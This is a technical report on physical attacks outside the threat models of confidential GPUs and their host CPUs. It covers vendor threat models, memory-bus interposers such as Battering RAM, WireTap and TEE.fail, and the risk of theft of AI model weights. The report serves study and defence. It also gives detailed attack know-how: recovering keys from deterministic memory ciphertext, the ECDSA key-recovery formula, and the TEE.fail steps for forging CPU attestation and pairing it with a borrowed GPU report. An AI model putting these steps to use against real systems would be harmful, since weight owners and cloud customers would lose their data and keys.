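# Physical attacks outside the threat models of confidential GPUs

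## What a confidential GPU protects, and how

Confidential computing is a group of processor features that keep code and data secret and unaltered while a computer is working on them. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or network, but a program has to decrypt the data to compute on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. A processor with these features isolates part of itself, the trusted execution environment (TEE), even from the machine's operating system and the company that runs the machine. CPUs had TEEs first. NVIDIA extended them to GPUs, the graphics processors on which large AI models run, with the H100, a data-center chip of its Hopper generation. Early access began in July 2023, and NVIDIA later made the feature generally available for virtual machines with a single GPU in version 12.4 of its CUDA software.

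A trained model is mostly a file of weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, so anyone who copies the file has the model. Frontier training costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by VentureBeat, and one such file may soon cost a billion dollars to produce. Yet its owner often has to run it on someone else's servers. A cloud provider may manage the encryption keys and the software environment and have privileged access to the servers, as CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, acknowledges in an October 2026 press release. The same month, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models use dedicated servers at third-party clouds, according to the Chinese outlet 界面新闻 in *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

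The operator's technicians and the contractors who service a server in a data center have physical access to it, as do the landlord's staff if the operator lets them in. Everyone who handled the server before it arrived also had access. A government can get the same access if it has authority over the site or recruits one of these people.

### Before the weights arrive

A confidential GPU needs a host CPU with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX to protect anything. These features let the CPU create a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The hypervisor, the program that divides a server among its tenants, can access the contents of an ordinary virtual machine, but the CPU blocks it from accessing those of a CVM. The CPU also encrypts each CVM's memory with a temporary key unique to that CVM. An engine in the CPU's memory controller encrypts data on the way to the memory modules and decrypts it on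 the way back. The customer's software, including NVIDIA's driver, runs inside the CVM.

NVIDIA publishes only outlines of what happens on the GPU's side. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together much of the rest from patents, the open parts of the driver and experiments on an H100.

When the H100 powers up, it starts from code in read-only memory on the die. That code and a key fused into the chip form the root of trust, on which every later check rests. Several small processors on the die then start in turn, and each runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA, which is called secure boot. According to an NVIDIA engineer cited by Gu and colleagues, an external security chip starts first, if the board has one, followed by the Foundation Security Processor, then the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources, and last a security processor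 called SEC2. The driver supplies some of the firmware through unprotected memory, where an attacker on the host could alter it, but the signature check would then fail. The on-die root of trust was new in Hopper; NVIDIA had already added encrypted firmware, revocation of old firmware and countermeasures against fault injection (disturbing a chip so that it computes wrongly) in its two previous generations.

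Each H100 also has its own identity, based on a unique elliptic-curve key pair. According to Nertney's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (2023), NVIDIA burns the private key into the chip's fuses, keeps the public key, and destroys every other copy of the private key during manufacture. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that no software, firmware or host system can read the fused key. It is less clear which of the small processors uses the key. An NVIDIA talk assigned attestation to the Foundation Security Processor, while the company's patents assign it to SEC2. Gu and colleagues think the difference does not matter for security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That seems right for software attacks, but an attacker with a probe would care where on the die the key travels.

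Next, the driver in the CVM opens a session with the GPU through a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Each side sends the other a public value and combines the one it receives with its own private value. Both arrive at the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot work out from the public values. The driver and the GPU derive their session keys from this secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100: 32 for the copy engines that move bulk data, six for the GPU System Processor and six for SEC2.

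A Diffie–Hellman exchange also works with an impostor, so the customer still needs attestation, which provides evidence of what is at the other end. A verifier, which may run inside the CVM or as a remote service, sends the GPU a fresh random number. The GPU returns a signed report containing this number and 64 records, each with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a piece of firmware or configuration. The verifier then checks the report.

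- **The signature.** The GPU signs with an attestation key, which it derives from its fused secret and its firmware measurements. The fused identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and further certificates lead from there up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, so that a tampered driver cannot supply a false one, and asks NVIDIA's servers whether the company has revoked anything in the chain.
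- **The measurements.** NVIDIA publishes reference values for each version of its driver and firmware, and the verifier compares the 64 records with them.

If both checks succeed, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state, and it will accept programs.

### From the disk to the protected region

Up to this point the weights have been encrypted on the server's disk, and nothing on the server has had the key. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a key broker service holds the key and releases it only after attestation succeeds. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes one such exchange, which is part of a standard from the company OPAQUE. The software in the CVM asks the broker for a single-use challenge. The CPU then produces evidence that ties together the challenge, a measurement of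 the running software and a transport key, and so does the GPU if the owner requires it. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the weights' key so that only this workload can decrypt it. OPAQUE reports a successful run on an H100, but its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key.

The CVM now decrypts the weights into its private memory and must then send them to the GPU. The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, and the CPU cannot access the GPU's, so the two sides exchange data through a bounce buffer (or staging buffer), a region of ordinary CPU memory that the host can also read.

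1. The driver software in the CVM encrypts a block of weights with a session key and writes the ciphertext into the bounce buffer.
2. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext across PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its add-on devices.
3. The copy engine decrypts the block, checks that nobody has altered it, and writes the plaintext into the compute protected region, the large part of the GPU's memory that is closed to the host.
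4. The GPU's compute units read the weights from there and run the model. Results go back to the CVM by the same route, encrypted again.

AES-GCM with 256-bit keys encrypts the transfers. It mixes a counter into every message, so sending the same block of weights twice produces two unrelated ciphertexts. It also attaches a tag that the receiver recomputes, and the tags will not match if even one bit has changed. The receiver keeps its own count of messages, so if an attacker records a message and resends it later, the counts disagree and decryption fails.

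Gu and colleagues offer their description of the weights' route as reasoned speculation, because the part of CUDA that sends a customer's data to the GPU is closed-source. They could see which keys it fetched but not everything it did with them. Nertney describes the same route on NVIDIA's behalf, so the outline is probably right. He also reports that encryption on the CPU limited the link to about 4 gigabytes per second in 2023. At that rate, filling the 80 gigabytes of an H100 would take about 20 seconds. A model that stays in GPU memory only has to be loaded once, and afterwards only prompts and answers cross the link.

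A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from reading the protected memory and hides most of the control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the registers by reading the whole 16-megabyte window through which the host accesses them, which took more than four million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and all but 1,042 of the rest returned error codes. NVIDIA has not documented what the registers behind those 1,042 reads are for. In this mode the GPU also disables its debugging port and performance counters. The server's management controller, which normally gives technicians broad access to the machine, can read only basic data on the card's health.

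The traffic outside the firewall leaks a little information. Gu and colleagues found that command headers pass between the driver and the GPU in plaintext, so the host can track which commands are pending, and that the time some transfers take depends on their size. An attacker might infer from this what kind of work the GPU is doing, but Gu and colleagues did not recover any weights this way.

Inside the protected region, the compute units run plaintext code on plaintext data at full speed. The H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU die, holds the weights unencrypted for as long as the model is loaded. When the customer's session ends, the GPU deletes the session keys and overwrites its memory before anyone else can access that memory.

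### What an attacker would want

The model weights are the attacker's main target, and no one can revoke a stolen copy. An attacker can copy the weights directly wherever they exist in plaintext, or steal a key and use it to make the system release them.

Session keys are the shortest-lived of these keys. The GPU wipes them at every reset, and they decrypt only one session's traffic on one GPU. An attacker can decrypt the model's weights by recording the PCIe link while the model loads and getting the right copy engine's key before the GPU erases it. An attacker who starts recording after the model has loaded would get prompts and answers instead.

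The fused identity key never changes and is much more useful to an attacker, who could use it to imitate a GPU in software, sign a valid report for firmware that is not running, and complete the key exchange. The CVM would then encrypt the weights for the attacker. The key need not come from the customer's own GPU. The certificate chain establishes that NVIDIA made the chip, so unless the verifier accepts only particular devices, a key from any unrevoked H100 would work, including one that the attacker bought and destroyed while extracting the key. NVIDIA can revoke the certificate, but somebody has to notice the theft first. The report would not reveal it, because, as Help Net Security points out, a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the hardware or an attacker has already extracted it. The identity key signs and does not encrypt, so it should not let an attacker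 decrypt sessions recorded earlier.

The CPU also has an attestation key, which it uses to sign reports about the CVM, and this key may be a better target than the GPU's. An attacker who can forge these reports can pass off an ordinary virtual machine as a CVM, and the broker will then send it the key that decrypts the weights. If the broker also requires evidence from a GPU, the attacker could attach a real H100 to the false CVM, and the H100 would produce a valid report of its own condition. A flaw in the CPU's protection can therefore undo the GPU's, however well NVIDIA has built it.

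### Where the data can be met

Along the way, the weights and keys pass through five kinds of places that someone with physical access might try to reach. These are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to reach.

| Place | What is there | In what form, on an H100 server |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory modules | The CVM's memory, with the weights before transfer; the bounce buffer | CVM memory encrypted by the CPU; bounce buffer filled with session-key ciphertext |
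| PCIe link | Weights, prompts and answers in transit | Session-key ciphertext, with some plaintext headers |
| Links between GPUs | Parts of the model and intermediate results, when a model spans several GPUs | Plaintext in Hopper's multi-GPU mode |
| HBM | The loaded weights and the working data | Plaintext, inside the GPU package |
| The die, of the GPU or the CPU | Data in use, session keys, the fused identity key, the CPU's attestation key | Plaintext while in use |

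Memory modules and PCIe cards plug into sockets and slots, but the GPU die and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit inside a sealed package. The "sophisticated" physical attacks that would open this package are outside NVIDIA's threat model, which is the statement of which attacks a product is meant to resist.

Newer hardware changes some of the entries. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts the links between GPUs. It can also encrypt the PCIe link in hardware, without the bounce buffer, if the CPU supports this too. But Gu and colleagues found from the release notes of a later driver that both generations still used the bounce buffer. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA advertises a single trusted execution environment across a whole rack, and VentureBeat reports encryption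 on every bus among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Bus encryption ends where the data enter the chip, and the compute units still need plaintext.

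## Which physical attacks vendors exclude, and why

NVIDIA divides physical attacks into "basic" and "sophisticated" ones and commits to resisting only the basic ones. Nertney set out this boundary in a July 2023 paper, and Nertney and Mandakolathur kept it when they extended the paper to Blackwell in August 2025. The threat model also covers software attacks, attacks on the cryptography, and attempts to restore old firmware or data, but it excludes denial of service.

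Neither edition explains what makes an attack sophisticated. The best guide to what counts as "basic" is NVIDIA's goal, set in both editions, that interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory must not leak data or code. An interposer here is a circuit that an attacker places between two components to record or alter their signals. DDR is the type of memory on the modules that plug into a server's main board.

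### Where each vendor draws the line

NVIDIA says its goals follow the charter of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group within the Linux Foundation. The consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) gives examples of basic and sophisticated physical attacks. Basic attacks include monitoring a bus or a cache, plugging an attack device into an existing port such as PCIe or USB-C, and the cold boot attack, in which someone reads memory chips shortly after the power goes off, while they still hold data. Sophisticated attacks, such as scraping away the layers of a chip and probing it with an electron microscope, typically need long-term or invasive access to the hardware.

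A similar boundary applies to attacks made before the hardware reaches the customer. Adding a debugging port to a board during shipping is in scope, but tampering with the processor at the factory, or with the keys as the manufacturer creates them, is not. Measuring a processor's power consumption is not clearly in or out of scope. The consortium describes a simple case in which a program does one operation for each 0 in a secret key and two for each 1, so an attacker can read the key bit by bit from a trace of the power consumption. The consortium holds chip vendors, other suppliers and application developers jointly responsible for preventing such leaks.

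Gu and colleagues are more specific than NVIDIA about attacks on the GPU itself. They assume an attacker can monitor and alter traffic between the CPU and GPU, load other firmware onto the card, or remove and reinstall it. They exclude decapsulation (removing the package to expose the silicon) to probe the internal connections or the HBM. This is an outside interpretation of NVIDIA's threat model, but it matches the consortium's examples.

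CPU vendors also exclude some attacks carried out well outside the chip. AMD (2020), the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, claims protection against cold boot attacks but excludes attacks on the integrity of memory while the machine is running, such as manipulating the DDR bus. Its threat table lists both kinds of attack but has no entry for an attacker who only listens to the bus. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack of that kind. AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that "physical vector attacks are out of scope", citing the same table. Taken literally, this would exclude even the cold boot attacks that AMD claims to block. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD declined for the same reason to fix an attack that makes two addresses refer to the same memory location.

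SEV-SNP's integrity protection works only against software. The CPU keeps a table of who owns each page of memory and blocks writes from anyone else. The CPU makes this check when a program or device requests access. An interposer changes the signals after they leave the CPU, so the check can't detect the change.

Intel is more explicit about what its CPUs offer against physical attacks. A technical paper on memory protection (Intel, 2026) lists partial confidentiality, partial or no integrity protection depending on the mode, and no protection against replay, in which an attacker restores old memory contents. Confidentiality is partial because the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. The CPU encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and an attacker who watches one block for long enough can build a dictionary of the values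 it takes. Intel therefore claims confidentiality only against someone who sees the ciphertext once, as in a cold boot attack. Programmers can mix random values into sensitive data, but doing so once only makes the dictionary larger. Changing the random value on every write protects better but uses more memory.

Arm designs processors that other companies build. Nertney listed Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture as a possible host for the H100, although the 2025 edition names only Intel and AMD. Arm (2021) promises that an application does not have to trust the hypervisor or any hardware outside the parts that enforce the protection. Arm's position on physical attackers is unsettled. One chapter sets security requirements for protecting memory outside the chip, but Arm published the appendix on external threats with a note saying that it was out of date and would be revised or removed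 in a later version.

| | PCIe link read or altered | Memory read after power-off | Memory bus read while running | Memory altered or replayed | Package opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential Computing Consortium | In scope | In scope | In scope | Varies by vendor | Out |
| NVIDIA GPUs | In scope | Host memory left to CPU vendor | A stated goal, but left to CPU vendor | Host memory left to CPU vendor | Out |
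| Intel CPUs | Left to the CVM's software | Covered | Out | Out; one mode detects some changes | Not addressed in the memory papers |
| AMD CPUs | Left to the CVM's software | Covered | Not listed in 2020; out in 2025 | Out | Out, under the 2025 reply |
| Arm architecture | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| AMD GPUs, Google TPUs | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

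The last row is open because AMD's statements concern its CPUs. Its SEV-SNP threat model treats every PCIe device as untrusted, so we can't infer AMD's position on its own GPUs from it. Google's position on its TPUs, the accelerators it designs for its own data centers, is also unclear.

### The gap between the GPU and its host

NVIDIA's goal mentions DDR, but the H100's own memory is HBM. The DDR memory in a GPU server belongs to the CPU, and Nertney and Mandakolathur leave its protection to "facilities provided by the CPU vendors". Those vendors, Intel and AMD, both exclude interposers on the DDR bus, so a customer who reads only NVIDIA's paper would wrongly conclude that the system resists them.

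The gap also affects data that NVIDIA encrypts, because the CVM's memory holds the PCIe session keys as well as the weights. The security of PCIe encryption therefore depends on the weaker encryption of host memory.

A second gap is on NVIDIA's own hardware, where Hopper GPUs send data to each other over NVLink in plaintext. In 2023, Nertney described tapping the PCIe or NVLink connections as the easiest attack to visualize, and answered that the GPU encrypts everything that enters or leaves it. The corresponding sentence in the 2025 edition mentions only PCIe. Listening to a link between two components is bus monitoring, which the consortium counts as a basic attack. On a Hopper server with eight GPUs working together, such an attack may therefore reach parts of the model in plaintext.

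### What Intel gave up for larger memory

Intel's CPUs once had the memory integrity and freshness protection that is now missing. Intel first released Software Guard Extensions (SGX) for PCs. SGX lets a program set up an enclave, a small protected region for its most sensitive code and data. The original memory encryption engine kept the enclave's memory secret and also let the CPU detect whether anyone had altered it (integrity) or put old contents back (freshness).

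To do this, the engine stored a tag and a counter for each line of memory, and changed the counter with every write. If an attacker altered a line, it would no longer match its tag, and if they restored an old line with its old tag, the pair would not match the current counter. Restoring the old counter too would not help, because further counters protected it in a tree whose top stayed on the CPU die, out of an interposer's reach.

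Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), writing for Intel in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, explain that the tree used up bandwidth, because the CPU had to fetch several levels of it from memory along with the data, and took up memory that the server's owner had paid for. Intel could enlarge the protected region by adding storage on the die, but the region would grow only in proportion to the storage added, or by adding levels to the tree. Each new level would make the region eight times larger but add another step to the checks, and a thousandfold increase would take four more levels. Meanwhile, customers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves, so small regions were no longer enough.

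Intel removed the integrity tree from the later server version of SGX. There, the CPU only encrypts the memory, which adds a small delay to each access, and a machine with two processors can protect up to a terabyte.

Removing the tree would also have allowed some software attacks, which Intel found ways to stop with less overhead. Server memory has spare bits for correcting errors, and Intel uses one of them to record whether a line belongs to an enclave. If ordinary software reads an enclave's line, it gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has written, the CPU treats this as an attack and disables SGX. Trusted firmware also checks at startup that no two addresses in the protected region map to the same memory.

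None of this stops an attacker with an interposer. Johnson and colleagues' table comparing the old and new versions shows that the new one loses integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks. A footnote says its confidentiality holds only if the attacker cannot see the ciphertext change, a limit Intel still states today.

The same paper shows that Intel kept secrecy, integrity and replay protection on the link between two processors on one board, which is also exposed to probes. Protecting a link requires the hardware to store much less than protecting memory does, because each end needs only a running count of messages, as on NVIDIA's PCIe connection. Memory needs a separate counter for each of its billions of lines, since the CPU may read them back in any order and after any delay. Dropping those counters also made memory encryption deterministic, because the CPU no longer had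 a value that changed from one write to the next.

Overhead is a sound reason to exclude replay protection over a large memory, but a weaker reason to exclude integrity protection alone. Intel now offers a mode that stores a short integrity tag in the error-correction bits, which uses no extra bandwidth but somewhat reduces reliability.

### How well the other reasons hold up

The vendors also argue that physical attacks are too hard to matter. AMD called attacks on a running memory bus "very complex" and said that they need considerable local access and resources. That judgement was reasonable in 2020 but no longer is. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as cheap and simple. The attacker places a small piece of hardware between a memory module and its slot, which takes about three minutes. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel,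 which the server's operator can easily do.

The argument is stronger for attacks inside the package. Gu and colleagues expect that trying to open a modern GPU package would carry a high risk of destroying the chip, because the package has many layers and dense connections. They give no figures for the cost or the failure rate. An attacker who wants the weights in a running GPU fails if the chip is destroyed, because the memory loses its contents. The risk matters much less to an attacker who wants a fused identity key, because they can practise on other chips.

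The Confidential Computing Consortium makes the difficulty argument more carefully. Its aim is for attacks on a TEE not to be "economically or logically viable", but it adds that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently. By this standard, which attacks can be excluded depends on the value of the data on the server. A million-dollar attack would not be worthwhile for stealing one company's payroll data, but it could be for stealing model weights that cost a billion dollars to produce.

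Vendors also exclude these attacks because someone else already guards the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur treat restricted entry and vetted technicians as part of securing a server, though not sufficient by themselves. Intel has tried to let customers check this protection. In *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks*, it advises customers to understand the physical protection of the platforms they rely on, and notes that a platform's owner can use attestation certificates to identify which machines it controls. A customer could then refuse to send data to a machine in an unknown building.

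This would stop a thief, or a fraudster who has bought a server and set it up at home, but not the operator, whose own guards and technicians have access. A government with authority over the site could also order the guards to let its people in, and the certificates would still be correct.

The last reason is that the products were designed to stop other kinds of attack. AMD developed SEV so that cloud customers could protect their virtual machines from the provider's administrators and from bugs in its hypervisor. These threats reach a server over the network, and an attacker who exploits one of them can repeat the attack on many machines without entering a building. This explanation fits SEV but not the whole history of confidential computing. The blog Unmitigated Risk traces SGX to the protection of copyrighted content on desktop computers, a use that Johnson and colleagues also list.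 The likely attacker in that case was the computer's owner, who had physical access to the machine and unlimited time. Intel's first design accounted for such an attacker, and the weaker protection came with the move to the cloud.

### The vendors and their critics

The vendors' case is a good one for most customers. A customer using a confidential server no longer has to trust the hypervisor, the operator's administrators or the other tenants, and the server still runs at an acceptable speed. A physical attacker has to reach the machine in person, and must repeat the attack on each machine unless it yields a key that works elsewhere. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications but still gives significant defense in depth. The vendors also gave notice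 of the exclusions, AMD publishing its table in 2020 and Intel in 2021. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says only that the new attack leaves its earlier statement unchanged.

Critics reply that physical access is exactly what customers want protection from. HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, told Ars Technica he was surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude it "when it's the entire point" (*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, 2025). The article adds that the chipmakers promote their products for servers at the edge of a network, often in remote places where physical access is a leading threat. It also says that none of the vendors makes the exclusions prominent, and that more than a dozen other organizations gave confusing, misleading or false assurances. Some users, including Meta, add their own protections.

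The complaint about notice is partly fair. Intel's table is clear to an engineer who finds it, but Intel does not plan to issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) for the interposer attacks on SGX, so a customer who follows that catalogue would not learn of them there. NVIDIA's papers are less clear, because they list protection from DDR interposers as a goal and leave readers to work out that another company is responsible for it.

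The critics' main point, that customers must still trust the cloud operator, is harder to answer. The Confidential Computing Consortium says that the unauthorized parties a TEE keeps out can include the owner of the infrastructure and "anyone else with physical access to the hardware". The paper by Johnson and colleagues in which Intel gave up replay protection opens with the promise that cloud operators would like to make to their customers, "you don't have to trust us". Intel's design largely keeps that promise with respect to the operator's software and administrators, but customers must still trust the operator not to put a device on the memory bus. Intel effectively concedes this when it advises them to find out who guards the machine.

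## Interposers on the server board

An interposer on the memory bus sits between a memory module and its slot, so every signal between the CPU and that module passes through it. A passive interposer only records the signals, while an active one changes some of them.

### What crosses the memory bus

When the CPU needs data that isn't in its caches, it sends an address and a command to the memory module, and the data travel on separate wires. Memory encryption covers only the data. The addresses stay readable because the memory chips need them to locate the data.

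Addresses alone can reveal a lot. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded the signals on the address wires and worked out in detail which parts of its memory a protected program was using (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). If a program looks up words in a dictionary, for instance, the address of each lookup can reveal the word. The CPU's caches limited the attack, because a request reaches the bus only when the data is not in the last cache.

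The attacks of 2025 exploited the encrypted data as well.

### Why deterministic encryption leaks

Intel and AMD encrypt memory with AES in a mode called XTS, or in its close relative XEX. For each 16-byte block, the CPU computes

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where P is the plaintext, C is the ciphertext, E is AES encryption under the memory key, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. T is called the tweak, and the CPU derives it from the block's address. Because of the tweak, the same data at two addresses give two unrelated ciphertexts. But nothing in the formula changes over time, which is what makes the encryption deterministic.

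A toy example shows how this can reveal a secret. Suppose a program multiplies a public point P on an elliptic curve by a secret number k. (Curve points can be added, so 3P means P + P + P.) Let k be 142, which is 10001110 in binary. Many programs process k a few bits at a time. Split into two-bit pieces, k is 10, 00, 11, 10. These are the base-4 digits 2, 0, 3, 2, since 2×64 + 0×16 + 3×4 + 2 = 142.

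The program first computes the four multiples of P that it might need, in a fixed order, and each one passes through the same slot in memory. The attacker knows the order because the program is public, and records the ciphertext that appears in the slot each time.

| Value in the slot | Ciphertext on the bus (shortened) |
|---|---|
| 0P | 9F41 |
| 1P | 27C8 |
| 2P | E05B |
| 3P | 6AD3 |

The program then goes through the digits of k and copies the multiple for each one into the same slot. The interposer records E05B, 9F41, 6AD3, E05B. The attacker looks these up in the table and reads off the digits of k, which are 2, 0, 3, 2, without decrypting anything or learning the memory key.

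Real secrets are longer but not much harder to read. Reading a 256-bit number in four-bit pieces takes a table of sixteen entries and 64 lookups. Chuang, Seto and colleagues use a similar example in *Poster: TEE.fail* to explain how they recovered an Intel key from a single signature.

One ECDSA signature is enough to recover the private key if the attacker learns the secret number used to make it. To sign a message with hash h, the signer picks a fresh secret number k, multiplies a public point by k to get r, and computes s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n, where d is the permanent private key and n is a public constant. The signature is the pair (r, s). Anyone who knows k, h and the signature can compute d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n.

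Cryptographic libraries already use constant-time code, which performs the same steps and accesses the same addresses whatever the secret is, so neither its timing nor its address pattern reveals the secret. But it still writes values that depend on the secret, and if the encryption is deterministic, an attacker can recognize when those values recur.

The table method works only when a slot can hold just a few values and the attacker can label them in advance. A 16-byte block of model weights meets neither condition, because it holds eight 16-bit numbers in any of 2¹²⁸ combinations and the attacker does not know them beforehand. A passive interposer therefore threatens the keys that protect the weights much more than the weights themselves.

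### Three attacks in 2025

Two teams published three interposer attacks on server CPUs in 2025.

| | Memory | Protection attacked | Method | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Active | Under €50 | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory; bypass of the firmware defenses against an earlier attack |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Passive | Up to about $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
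| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Passive | Under $1,000 | Intel provisioning key, forged CPU reports; signing keys from an AMD CVM |

Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, followed from BadRAM, a 2024 attack that the Leuven team had helped to publish. Both attacks rely on aliasing, or making two addresses refer to the same memory cell. Johnson and colleagues had described how a malicious SGX enclave can get around the ownership checks and reach another enclave's memory if two addresses inside the protected region share a cell. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with firmware that checks for aliases when the machine starts.

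The new interposer behaves normally during startup, so the check finds nothing, and then begins redirecting addresses. The attacker can then replay old ciphertext, and the CPU will decrypt it. According to Intel, this lets the attacker read and write SGX-protected memory at will. KU Leuven says the module costs less than 50 euros. It is cheap because it does not have to record anything at the speed of the bus, which is the expensive part of a passive attack. SecurityWeek reports that the team also published everything needed to build one, so a later attacker would not have to pay for development.

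WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used the table method on SGX, and the same group then extended it to DDR5 as TEE.fail. The extension matters for GPUs because, according to Intel, WireTap and Battering RAM affect only the third generation among its Xeon processors. That generation has SGX but not TDX, so it cannot host a confidential GPU. TEE.fail covers the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6, which can host one. AMD's DDR4 generation, Milan, supports SEV-SNP, so Battering RAM is relevant to some older GPU servers with AMD processors.

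Chuang and colleagues compare their budget of under $1,000 with earlier estimates of about $170,000, for which they cite Lee and colleagues. They saved money by buying second-hand parts and an outdated logic analyzer, an instrument that records digital signals, which its maker had not intended for DDR5. They assembled the interposer with only tweezers and simple soldering irons. Their figure covers equipment but not the labor of a skilled team, though a state could easily afford both.

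The only new interposer from 2026 in this literature works on a different bus. *Hello Again* describes a circuit board that sits between a laptop's processor and the flash chip that stores its firmware. Some of these chips contain a counter that can only go up, which lets the processor detect when someone restores old contents. The researchers found that chips from Winbond leak a key that lets an attacker forge the counter. They also found a flaw in how AMD uses such chips, which an attacker can exploit even if the chip itself is sound. They demonstrated the setup on the main board of a Framework laptop, so the result does not carry over directly to servers. It does show that when the counter sits outside the processor, the check for old contents needs as much care as encryption.

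### What else the attacker needed

TEE.fail required more than an interposer. Intel requires at least eight memory modules, or sixteen channels with DDR5, before it enables SGX or TDX, and the equipment could monitor only one channel. Chuang and colleagues therefore modified the operating system kernel to place the data they wanted on the right module. They also had to force the data out of the CPU's caches and onto the bus, and control the protected program's progress closely enough to know which step they were recording.

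A technician with a few minutes alone at the server could therefore install the device but not complete the attack, which also requires control of the host software. The operator of a data center has both kinds of access, and so does a state that can direct the operator. A state that has only recruited a technician would need another way to control the host software, such as exploiting a flaw in it.

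Even so, attacks on memory generally require less of the attacker than fault injection does, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a study of AMD's security processor.

### From one CPU key to a borrowed GPU

TEE.fail is the most important of the three for confidential GPUs because Chuang and colleagues traced its consequences as far as an AI service.

The attack exploited the chain of keys behind Intel's attestation. A small enclave, signed by Intel, holds a Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel certifies for each CPU. The enclave normally uses this key to certify a second key, which another Intel enclave uses to sign reports about CVMs.

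1. The researchers watched the first enclave make a signature and recovered the provisioning key. The machine had the status "UpToDate", meaning that by Intel's own assessment it was fully patched and trusted.
2. They used the provisioning key to certify an attestation key of their own.
3. With their own key, they signed reports about CVMs that did not exist. A remote customer could not tell these reports from real ones, and the researchers could produce them on any CPU.
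4. They added an NVIDIA attestation that came from a GPU in a different computer.

The researchers tested the last two steps on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software inside TDX. Two applications built on dstack, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

An attacker could borrow the GPU's report because it does not show which CVM the GPU is attached to, or whether it is attached to one at all. The report contains the verifier's fresh random number, which shows only that a genuine NVIDIA GPU in the reported state answered just now. Normally the software in the CVM supplies the missing link by opening the session with its own GPU, and the customer relies on the CPU's report to confirm that this software is the right one. Once the CPU's report is false, other software can replace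 it, pass the random number to a GPU elsewhere and return that GPU's report.

The attack broke Intel's memory encryption, then exploited the lack of a link between the CVM's attestation report and the GPU's. It did not break any NVIDIA component. The GPU's fused key stayed in the chip, its signature was genuine, and its firmware matched its report. Nobody read the GPU's memory or decrypted its PCIe traffic. Binding the two reports together would stop an attacker from borrowing another GPU's report, but not from forging the CVM's report and attaching a real GPU to the false CVM.

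As with the GPU's identity key, an attacker can extract the provisioning key from a machine bought for the purpose. A key broker that accepts any up-to-date Intel CPU will then release the key to the weights. Accepting only listed machines prevents this, but doesn't stop an attacker who can put an interposer on a listed machine.

Chuang and colleagues also showed that an attacker can skip attestation. Secret Network, a blockchain system with a market value of $57 million, shares a master key among the SGX enclaves of the computers that run it. The researchers recorded one computer's enclave as it used its private Diffie–Hellman key, recovered that key, and could then obtain the master key. A key broker's exchange with a CVM also depends on a private key in the CVM's memory. Nobody has reported stealing a frontier model's key in this way, but the Secret Network attack is the closest public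 precedent.

On AMD's newest processors, the team recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, as it ran inside a CVM, even though the code was constant-time. The processors also had AMD's ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory, but an interposer reads the same ciphertext from the wires. The poster reports no theft of AMD's own attestation key, probably because that key belongs to a security processor on the die, whereas Intel's enclave uses ordinary memory. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes extracting the key's root secret from Milan processors using only software.

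### The replies

Intel and AMD responded to all these attacks by pointing to the limits they had already published. AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel offered customers one technical option, the cryptographic integrity mode available on fifth-generation Xeons and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores. Intel says this mode gives additional protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM.

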